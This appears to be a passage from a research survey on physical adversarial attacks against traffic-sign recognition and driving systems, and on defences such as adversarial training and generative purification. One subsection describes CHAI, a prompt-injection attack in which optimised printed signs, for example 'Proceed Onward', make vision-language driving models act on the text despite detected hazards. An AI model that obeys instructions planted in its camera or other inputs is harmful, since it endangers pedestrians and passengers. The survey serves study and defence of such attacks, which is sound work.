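A survey of 121 people tested whether the posters count as adversarial examples. When shown the posters, 21% of people said the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% said the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Pictures from an earlier diffusion attack scored higher on the daily-life question, at 63%, but they contained the word "STOP", and 68% of people took them for real signs.

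Ma and colleagues also removed one feature of the stop sign at a time. Without the word, 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still did so 82% of the time. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the detector. The detector relied more than people did on shape and colour, and less on the text. A red octagon with a panda on it is arguably still close to a stop sign, so part of the attack's success comes from keeping real features of the sign instead of disguising noise.

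### An edge patch without a discriminator

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) disguise a patch by confining it to a thin ring along the edge of a road sign, which leaves the number or symbol clear. Their method, TSEP-Attack, uses a segmentation model to find the outline and a U-Net generator, the same type of network as in PS-GAN, to fill the ring. The generator is trained to lower the classifier's score for the true class while keeping the ring's colour and texture close to those of the sign.

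They left out the discriminator, arguing that a generator and discriminator often give conflicting gradients, train slowly and become unstable, and that a patch with a fixed shape and position leaves little room to satisfy both. They did not train a version with a discriminator to check this.

In digital tests, the attack reached success rates of 80% to 92% on four sign classifiers. The physical test used signs printed on A4 paper, photographed with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and cropped. Attacks made for GTSRB-CNN succeeded against it 78.3% of the time and against the other three 43.3% to 51.7% of the time. All four networks had classified the clean prints correctly. Success fell with distance, and the range was as short as in the 2017 tests with A4 prints. Cropping the photographs also made the task easier than detection.

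Ji and colleagues measured realism only with automatic scores. Their ring scored 0.929 on structural similarity to the original picture, and a gaudy patch in the style of Brown and colleagues scored 0.959. The gaudy patch scored higher because it leaves most of the picture untouched, not because people would overlook it.

### Do these results favour leaving GANs behind?

Researchers have largely moved to diffusion models. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave image quality, mode collapse and the need for careful tuning as reasons to avoid GANs. Their method repeatedly adds noise to a patch, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise with guidance from a text description, and adjusts the patch to hide people from the detector. They report more natural patches but describe the attack performance as only acceptable. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based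 on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also reports more natural-looking patches, with competitive attack strength. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists four diffusion methods for attacking detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

The physical results for DiffSign and TSEP-Attack are weaker evidence for moving from GANs to diffusion models than they first appear, because neither study compared its method with a GAN. Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with pixel attacks and an earlier diffusion method. Ji and colleagues criticize GANs for unstable training, which is consistent with what Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw when they trained a GAN and a patch together. However, this criticism does not apply to a GAN trained before the attack.

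Diffusion models have a practical advantage over GANs because a text description lets the attacker choose almost any subject, while a GAN can generate only the kinds of picture it trained on. But a diffusion model also depends on its training data. When Ma and colleagues asked for a Chinese speed limit sign, which Stable Diffusion had learned little about, the attack's success rate in simulation was 14.6%. Starting the search from a picture of the real sign raised it to 82.5%.

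## Do attacks on sign recognition work on cars that are on sale?

Attacks on sign recognition sometimes work on cars that are on sale, but much less often than tests on research models suggest. In the largest published test, printed patterns intended to hide a road sign worked in 6 of 90 runs. In a later test, posters designed to look like a sign to the car but not to people worked in 97% of runs. Many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, which makes a real sign hard to hide and a false one easy to add. No published test on a production car appears to have used a pattern made with a GAN.

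### From a camera frame to the brakes

A detector's error on one frame has to pass through several more steps before it can make the car move wrongly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe the usual stages. An object detector processes each frame, a tracker links detections of the same object across frames, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The car then moves, the camera records a new view, and the cycle repeats.

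The tracker filters out most isolated detection errors. It starts a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after $R$ consecutive frames without it. In Baidu's driving system Apollo, $H$ is 4 and $R$ is 6. In Autoware.AI, another driving system, they are 3 and 5. Neither system therefore starts a track for a false stop sign that appears in a single frame, and both keep tracking a real sign that disappears for one frame.

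The protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. Suppose an attack has the same chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the attack hides the sign in six given frames in a row is one in a million. The probability is 12% if the chance per frame is 70%, and 74% if it is 95%. At 20 frames a second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres.

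Other sources of information can also partly correct the camera's errors. A laser scanner or radar can detect a panel beside the road but generally can't read the message on it. A car with a stored map that includes speed limits or the positions of stop signs can compare the map with the camera's reading. But maps go out of date and often omit temporary signs, so designers can't always give the map priority over the camera.

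A stop sign detection has to reach the car's planner while there is still room to stop at the line. Under hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. A late detection of a speed limit sign can still change the car's speed, because the limit applies to the road beyond the sign.

The driver is the last safeguard in most cars on sale. A driver who sees a stop sign that the car has missed can still brake if there is time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react. An attack on a stop sign would usually give an attentive driver more time to respond.

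### Fooling most frames without changing the driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested how much of an attack's effect remains after these stages. They chose the strongest published attacks for hiding a stop sign from four detectors. These were RP2 (the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues) and two later methods, SIB and FTE. The team reproduced RP2 and FTE, and obtained the SIB images from the researchers who made them.

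The researchers printed full-sized signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. The camera followed the line a car would take, whereas many earlier tests had moved it straight towards the sign. They measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance bands, then dropped detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It approached the stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

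The strongest attack, RP2 on YOLOv2, had a success rate of 71.2% on the detector, but the car stopped at the line in every run with every combination of attack and detector.

The 71.2% figure is misleading because it is the average miss rate over the nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 could not find an unaltered sign from far away either.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Sign with RP2 pattern detected |
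|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The average miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated in the same way, was 66.4%, so the pattern added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack worked best within 5 metres, where the car can no longer stop in time.

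The SIB attack on YOLOv3 shows how the tracker compensates for missed detections. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. If errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign six times in a row is less than one in a million, so the system keeps tracking the sign until the car brakes.

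The simulation probably made the car look somewhat safer than it would be, because it removed detections independently of one another. Real misses are likely to cluster, since glare or an awkward angle lasts for several frames, and consecutive misses delete a track. The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. When Wang, Luo and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made a car travelling at 35 mph run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's. With that braking limit, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and the attack works much better at such distances.

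### Redesigning the attack for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks. Earlier methods trained the pattern on signs of many sizes and gave every size in pixels equal weight, but a car's camera doesn't record all sizes equally often. By the geometry of a simple camera, a sign of real size $L$ at distance $D$ appears

$$s=\frac{Lf}{D}$$

pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is therefore proportional to $1/s^2$.

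Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels films a 76 cm sign. The sign grows from 25 to 51 pixels as the car drives from 30 to 15 metres away, and from 51 to 101 pixels as it drives from 15 to 7.5 metres away. The second stretch takes half as long, so the camera records half as many frames, but weighting all sizes equally gives that stretch about twice as many training examples as the first. The first change corrects this weighting.

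The second change limits training to distances between the car's braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. When training covers a wider range, the pattern has to work at close distances too, and Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this weakens it at the distances where it could affect the car.

The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the car passed the stop line.

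| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also required smoothing the pattern. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to respond from farther away, where the sign is small and easier to hide. Each figure comes from ten runs.

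The later stages protected pedestrians less well, even against an unimproved attack. When the researchers simulated pedestrians wearing a patterned T-shirt from earlier work, the car hit them in 47% of runs on average. With the redesigned pattern, it hit them in 82%. The tracker therefore compensates for weak attacks on a detector but not strong ones. An attacker who knows the detector and the car's braking distance can often make an attack strong enough, but attackers who target production cars rarely know the detector.

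### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the same three attacks on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Each earlier test had covered a single vehicle model, so it was hard to tell whether the results applied to others.

They tested four car models without identifying them, and published a list of five candidates that includes one decoy. They estimate that the tested systems make up at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

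The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they made each pattern against one of two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also fool the cars. They attacked stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Four cars, two signs, three attacks and two detectors would give 48 combinations, but they tested 30, presumably because not every car reads both kinds of sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph and counted the attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign.

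The attacks succeeded in all three runs for two combinations and in none of the runs for the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The two successes show that a pattern made on a public detector can reliably hide a sign from a car on sale. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one of eight cases, so any single combination that failed could be more vulnerable than it looked. Together, though, the failures are strong evidence that success rates were low overall. If all 28 combinations had a true success rate of even 10%, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about one in 7,000.

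Poor transfer between detectors is one likely reason for the failures. In a digital test by Ma and colleagues, SIB's false stop signs, made against YOLOv3, fooled that detector 98.6% of the time but fooled YOLOv5 only 0.5% of the time and Faster R-CNN 20.4%. The test added false signs rather than hiding real ones, but the same overfitting to one detector would weaken a hiding attack on a carmaker's own network.

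UC Irvine's (2025) public statement on the study gave a more alarming impression than these figures do. It stressed the low cost and ease of "sticker attacks" and described cars missing real signs and detecting signs that do not exist. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks. The study assessed false signs by calculation, using a feature the researchers discovered during the tests.

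### Why cars remember signs

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the camera stopped detecting it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object after a number of missed frames, but in these cars the sign's position on the road determines how long it stays in memory. This makes sense in normal driving, because a lorry can block a stop sign from view just before the junction, and the car still has to stop.

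This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the car has $n$ separate opportunities to register a sign during its approach, and the attack succeeds with probability $a$ at each one, independently. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Their success rates over the whole approach are therefore

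$$P_{\text{hide}}=a^n\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a car has ten opportunities to detect a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it at each one, the sign stays hidden throughout in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of cases. If an attack has a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each opportunity, at least one false sign appears in $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of cases.

| Success at each opportunity | Real sign stays hidden over ten | False sign registers at least once in ten |
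|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

To succeed in 90% of approaches, an attacker needs a 99% success rate at each opportunity when hiding a sign, but only 21% when adding one.

The same is true for any number of opportunities $n$. Since the success rate $a$ is at most 1, $a^n$ is at most $a$, and $1-(1-a)^n$ is at least $a$. Hiding is therefore never easier than appearing if both attacks have the same success rate at each opportunity.

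Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which is almost identical. If all ten opportunities always had the same outcome, a 90% attack would hide the sign in 90% of approaches and a 10% attack would add one in 10%. The true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent opportunities. An opportunity is also more than one frame, because a car that requires several consecutive detections will not register a sign it detects only once.

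### Scoring attacks at the level of the car

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to define two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. These measures estimate how often the whole sign recognition system would be wrong, taking its memory into account, whereas earlier papers mostly reported the share of frames in which the detector was wrong. Under SysHA, a hiding attack succeeds only if the car does not register the sign in time. Under SysAA, an appearing attack succeeds once the false sign enters the car's memory.

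Applying these measures to earlier attacks showed that a success rate based on frames could differ by about 50 percentage points from the rate for the whole system. The gap in difficulty between hiding a real sign and making a fake one appear could reach 93.8 points or more. Two attacks with similar published success rates can therefore pose very different risks if one hides signs and the other adds them.

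The new scores also change how to interpret Ma and colleagues' results. Their false stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8% of frames at night, but they expect it to succeed every time against a system with spatial memory. That is consistent with the formula, which gives a 99.8% chance of at least one success in ten independent opportunities.

Spatial memory explains only part of the low success rate on production cars. One of the four cars had no spatial memory and still resisted every attack, probably because its network differed enough from the two public detectors that the patterns did not transfer. Memory also does not help if the detector misses the sign throughout the approach, as in the two successful combinations.

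The memory is designed for safety, but it also keeps a false stop sign until the car has passed the poster, even if the camera corrected its mistake several frames earlier. A shorter memory would reduce the risk from false signs but make real signs easier to hide.

### What the test left out

The cars travelled at 5 mph, far below the normal speed on a road with a 25 mph limit. At that speed, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with under 3 seconds at 25 mph, so its camera records about five times as many frames. This gives a car with spatial memory more chances to register the sign, though many of the extra frames are nearly identical. The slow speed probably helped the cars resist hiding attacks, which could succeed more often in normal traffic.

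All tests took place on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, in fairly constant light. Rain, dusk and headlights could weaken a printed pattern, but they could also make the sign itself harder to detect. Three runs per combination are too few to estimate a success rate for each one. Because the cars are anonymous, owners can't check whether a result applies to theirs, and carmakers can change the software after a test.

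The display was the only evidence of what the car had recognised. It doesn't show how the car would have driven, and a system could in principle use information that it doesn't display. Wang, Xie and colleagues also discuss the possibility that cars combine camera readings with maps. The display might then show a speed limit from a map even though the camera had missed the sign, and the test would record a failed attack.

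### Tests that add a sign

The newest test on production cars supports the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. Ma and colleagues road-tested their diffusion-generated DiffSign posters on cars from two leading brands, and the cars' displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs. The posters imitated a 5 km/h limit sign for one car, because it does not detect stop signs, and a "children crossing" sign for the other.

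On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed posters ahead of the car or off to the side, and a person in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away from the site until its memory had cleared, so that they would not count the same detection twice.

The difference between 6.67% and 97% should not be attributed entirely to memory, because the two studies used different cars and different ways of making the pattern. DiffSign also transferred well between public detectors, and its posters keep some of the shape and colour of real signs. But a vague resemblance to a sign was not enough without optimisation against a detector. In digital tests, when Ma and colleagues removed the loss that raises the detector's score for the false sign, success fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits.

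The 97% measures what the display showed, not whether the car slowed down. The emergency stops that Ma and colleagues report happened in a simulator, with a false stop sign. A false sign that appears on the display when the car is already too close to stop would count as a success on the road test but might not cause an emergency stop. A late detection matters more for a false speed limit than for a false stop sign, especially if the car's cruise control adopts the new limit automatically.

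Pictures made with diffusion models had already fooled a production car, without any optimisation against a detector. Researchers printed the 11 pictures that scored highest on public detectors and held them in front of the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them, though the attacks worked less reliably at different distances.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. The researchers had no access to the car's network, and they designed the perturbations for speed limit signs to make them less noticeable to people. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions. This result is compatible with the later failures because vulnerability varies greatly between cars.

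### Has anyone tested a GAN on a production car?

None of the three attacks in the four-car study (RP2, SIB and FTE) used a generator. Each adjusts the pattern directly, step by step, to lower a loss averaged over many sizes and backgrounds. In the formula that Wang, Luo and colleagues use to summarise these attacks, the optimiser changes only the patch, and there is no latent code or discriminator.

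DiffSign uses a diffusion model, not a GAN. The published evidence for GAN attacks does not include production cars. PS-GAN's printed patches fooled a research classifier, and PhysGAN's advertisement fooled steering networks that its creators had trained.

Autonomous Vehicle International describes AdvWT, a newer method that generates signs with realistic-looking wear and damage. Thirty-two people rated the images nearly as natural as photographs of real damaged signs. The method fooled small networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNet almost every time, and images made to fool one of the eight recognition models tested often fooled others. The physical test used photographs of printed speed limit signs. These results are again for recognition models, and such results are a poor predictor of whether an attack works on cars.

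There is no clear reason to expect a GAN-generated pattern to work better on a production car than a directly optimised one. A GAN's speed is of little use to someone altering one sign. A more natural appearance might keep the pattern in place longer, but it does not help fool the car's detector. The best argument for using a generator is that its patterns might transfer better, since transfer was the weak point in the four-car study. Some generators have this advantage in digital tests, but nobody has shown that it carries over to a sticker on a sign.

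### Planners without separate stages

The protection that tracking gives depends on how the car's software is organised. Some newer research systems use an end-to-end planner, a single network that goes from camera images to a planned path, and may not have a separate sign detector or a tracker with fixed rules for deleting an object.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches against several planners of this kind on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded driving. The attack, DERAIL, uses one patch for many scenes. Over all the recordings, the attack raised the share of cases in which the planner DiffusionDrive had an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one recording, it raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for both DiffusionDrive and another planner, GTRS-Dense. Those rates match one in six and two in six, so if the recording contained only six test cases, each planner had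 one more collision.

The patches never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way, and a planner trained with more varied images lost only 10.2% of its driving score. Perception errors still reached the planned path without a separate detector failing first. The tests used recorded scenes instead of a moving car, so they can't show whether the vehicle would have corrected its path from later frames.

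### When the car reads the attacker's words

Some experimental driving systems include a language model that receives camera images and describes in words what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with printed signs that had readable instructions on them. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a driving system that answers a chain of questions about the scene before it chooses an action.

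The wording alone was not always enough. In one example, DriveLM kept waiting for pedestrians when a sign said "Proceed", but the same word in slightly different colours made it drive on. The attack therefore searches for the text and its appearance, including colour, font, size and position. It tests each candidate on several images of a scene because the attacker can't know which image the car will record. The attacker needs to query the model and know its general instructions but does not need its weights.

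The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* notes that the 81.8% figure comes from a simulated driving environment. The physical test used a small robotic vehicle in a hallway, not a production car. The vehicle obeyed a sign reading "Proceed Onward" even though its model had detected a possible collision with obstacles. Burbano and colleagues report success rates of 87% or more for the robot experiments.

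CHAI exploits a different weakness from the one behind adversarial road signs. An adversarial stop sign works only if the network and a person read it differently, whereas with CHAI both read the same word. The Decoder reports that the model could still recognise the pedestrians and vehicles around it but followed the instruction. It treats text in the scene as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection. A conventional detector has no language model to take instructions from, so the word "Proceed" on a poster would not affect it in this way.

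The two weaknesses overlap slightly, since small changes in colour determined whether a command worked. But readable text does not depend on faint details that distance and printing destroy. Making a network more resistant to small pixel changes also would not stop it from following commands that it reads correctly.

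## What protects a vision classifier against generated attacks?

Adversarial training gives the best-tested protection against faint perturbations, including those made by generators. Even so, the strongest model on the standard leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. Defences that clean the image with a generative model scored well until attackers designed attacks specifically for them. Some defences have mathematical proofs, but only for narrow kinds of attack, and most of these proofs don't cover a large sticker or a complete synthetic sign.

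### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights to find allowed changes to the images that approximately maximize the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Suppose a network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.01 on the attacked version. Ordinary training uses the clean loss of about 0.1 and barely changes the weights, while adversarial training uses the attacked loss of about 4.6 and changes them a lot.

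The defence reduced AdvGAN's success rate from over 94% to under 30%, though the attacker did not know about it. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify only clean images.

RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, ranks defended models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Its main test uses CIFAR-10 images with no pixel changed by more than 8/255.

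| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, no additional images (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same design, 1 million synthetic images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Same design, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

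The last row is the best result on the leaderboard, and in June 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model first. All of the top ten models were trained on synthetic images or contain a network that was. The training recipes also changed between rows, so the images do not explain the whole gain. Still, supplying training data is the clearest way generative models have helped defenders. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's internal features also helped, raising a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

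In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model against a ten-step attack, which made each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The whole run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They predicted from smaller runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computation they added. Reaching human performance with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's data-centre chips.

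In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. Pictures that people also misread are not strictly adversarial examples, so part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself.

Robust accuracy is lower when there are more classes. The best known figure on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 42.66%. The leaderboard does not cover road signs.

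### What adversarial training costs

The leaderboard understates how much clean accuracy defended models lose. The first and last rows of the table differ by only about one point, but the ordinary network in the first row is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design. On average, the defended models were less accurate on clean images by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

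Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate in fog, which matters for cars. In *RobustBench*, the documentation for the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but a carmaker would have to check fog separately.

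### Does it help to train against a generator?

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image in every round. A generator could replace it and produce each perturbation in one pass. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained the classifier with weights $\theta$ and the generator with weights $\phi$ together:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \sum_i L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L\big(\theta,\,x_i+\epsilon G_\phi(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

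The generator's last layer keeps its output between $-1$ and 1, so no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The classifier replaces the GAN's discriminator, and no network checks whether the images look realistic.

The weakness of this method follows from the formula. One set of generator weights has to serve every image, whereas PGD can choose the best perturbation for each image separately. Therefore

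$$\max_\phi\sum_i L\big(\theta,x_i+\epsilon G_\phi(x_i),y_i\big)\ \le\ \sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

A classifier can overfit to the generator it was trained against, so that it resists every attack the generator can produce but still fails against projected gradient descent (PGD).

Wang and Yu saw an early form of this problem, in which the classifier overpowered the generator. Training settled at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more steps would have made it stronger. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps for each update of the classifier, and 25 on handwritten digits. A standard PGD attack in training takes ten steps, so much of the expected saving in computation disappears. They report results similar to PGD training against black-box attacks, which are easier to defend against than attacks by someone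 who has the model's weights.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, show that a classifier trained to resist one attack can remain vulnerable to others. On digit images with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, a fast gradient sign attack of size 0.3 raised an undefended classifier's error from 2.6% to 98.3%. Retraining on the attacked images reduced the error to 1.5%, but a new attack on the retrained classifier succeeded. They repeated this cycle for 80 rounds, and each early classifier resisted the attack it had just trained on but not the next one. Their improved defence, which also penalises sensitivity to the attack, was still somewhat vulnerable to perturbations from a neural network when the classifier had trained only against gradient attacks.

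Training against a weak PGD-like attack can fail in the same way. In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier learns to resist a one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10. A multi-step PGD method did better but needed several times as much computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another fast method whose robust accuracy was 40.23% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0.00% at 16/255.

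There is little evidence that training against a generator produces better classifiers than training against PGD. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), which uses a generator that turns random numbers into perturbations, reports robustness comparable to the best methods of its time without a loss of clean accuracy. But the RobustBench entry trained against a generator of diverse attacks has 34.95% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. The entry's network is smaller, which probably explains part of the difference. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also trains a generator and classifier together, but to make the generator a better attacker.

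A generator may be more useful as an addition to PGD training. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) starts with a digit classifier trained with PGD and searches a generator's latent codes for pairs of similar images that the classifier treats differently. About ten rounds of further training on these pairs raised robustness to $L_2$ perturbations by 8%.

### Defense-GAN

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and clean the image before it arrives. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images only. The idea is that its generator can draw a normal digit but not the odd noise that an attacker adds. For each incoming image $x$, the program works as follows:

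1. Draw several random latent codes.
2. Adjust each code by gradient descent to make the generated image closer to $x$, that is, to reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
3. Keep the code $z^*$ whose image is closest.
4. Give the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

Defense-GAN works without retraining the classifier or knowing the attack. Samangouei and colleagues tested it against one-step gradient attacks and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, and report that it was consistently effective and better than earlier defences. However, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) points out that the method is only as good as its GAN. If the generator draws a rare road sign badly, the defence may replace a genuine sign with a more common one.

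Part of the defence's apparent strength came from the difficulty of computing its gradient. An attacker has to backpropagate through hundreds of steps of the search for $z^*$, which gives unstable and nearly useless gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem in 2018 with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the difficult step with a simple one that gives similar output. Since $G(z^*)$ is supposed to look like $x$, the attack can treat the cleaning step as if it returned $x$ unchanged. The attack succeeded on 45% of digits with small perturbations.

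They also showed that the central idea was wrong, because some images the generator can produce look like ordinary digits and still fool the classifier. Even a perfect search would return such an image unchanged. Song and colleagues' unrestricted examples, which a GAN generates directly, are natural candidates for this attack.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models draw better pictures than GANs, so researchers tried them for the same job. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the incoming image,

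$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

and then has a diffusion model remove it. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, for example, the image keeps about 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A faint perturbation is lost in noise of that size, while the outline of a sign survives. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the sign.

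DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, which at the time would have rivalled the best adversarially trained models. The defence adds random noise and runs a long chain of steps, which makes its gradients hard to compute. In 2023, Lee and Kim computed the gradients more accurately and averaged them over many draws of the noise, as Expectation Over Transformation does for changes of view, and robust accuracy fell to about 47%.

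*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites three other studies that re-examine purification: DiffAttack, DiffHammer and DiffBreak. (This DiffAttack is not the photograph-altering method of the same name by Chen and colleagues.) DiffBreak criticizes the tests as well as the gradients. Many evaluations cleaned each attacked image only once, but an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one random draw lets it through. As with false road signs, a low chance of success at each attempt adds up, and a car's camera captures an altered sign many times during one approach.

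An attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning step succeeds much less often. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, simple iterated gradient attacks fooled a model protected by DiffPure 8.7% of the time, though a stronger transfer attack reached 41.3%.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Other defences have lost their advantage in the same way. MeanSparse, which damps small variations in the internal features of a trained network, raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators attacked MeanSparse with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without it. Bunzel's survey still gives 75.28% as the record. On another network, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but BPDA lowered it to 68.94%. RobustBench also lists four published defences that keep less than 2% accuracy under the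 standard attack.

Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimisation loop, unless they come with a proof of robustness. Defences that break these rules often make the gradient harder to find without making the classifier much harder to fool. Defense-GAN contains a loop and diffusion purification uses random noise, so neither qualifies.

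A defence's test score is an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack would lower it. The score is most informative when the attacker knew how the defence worked and tried to defeat it.

### Guarantees for small perturbations

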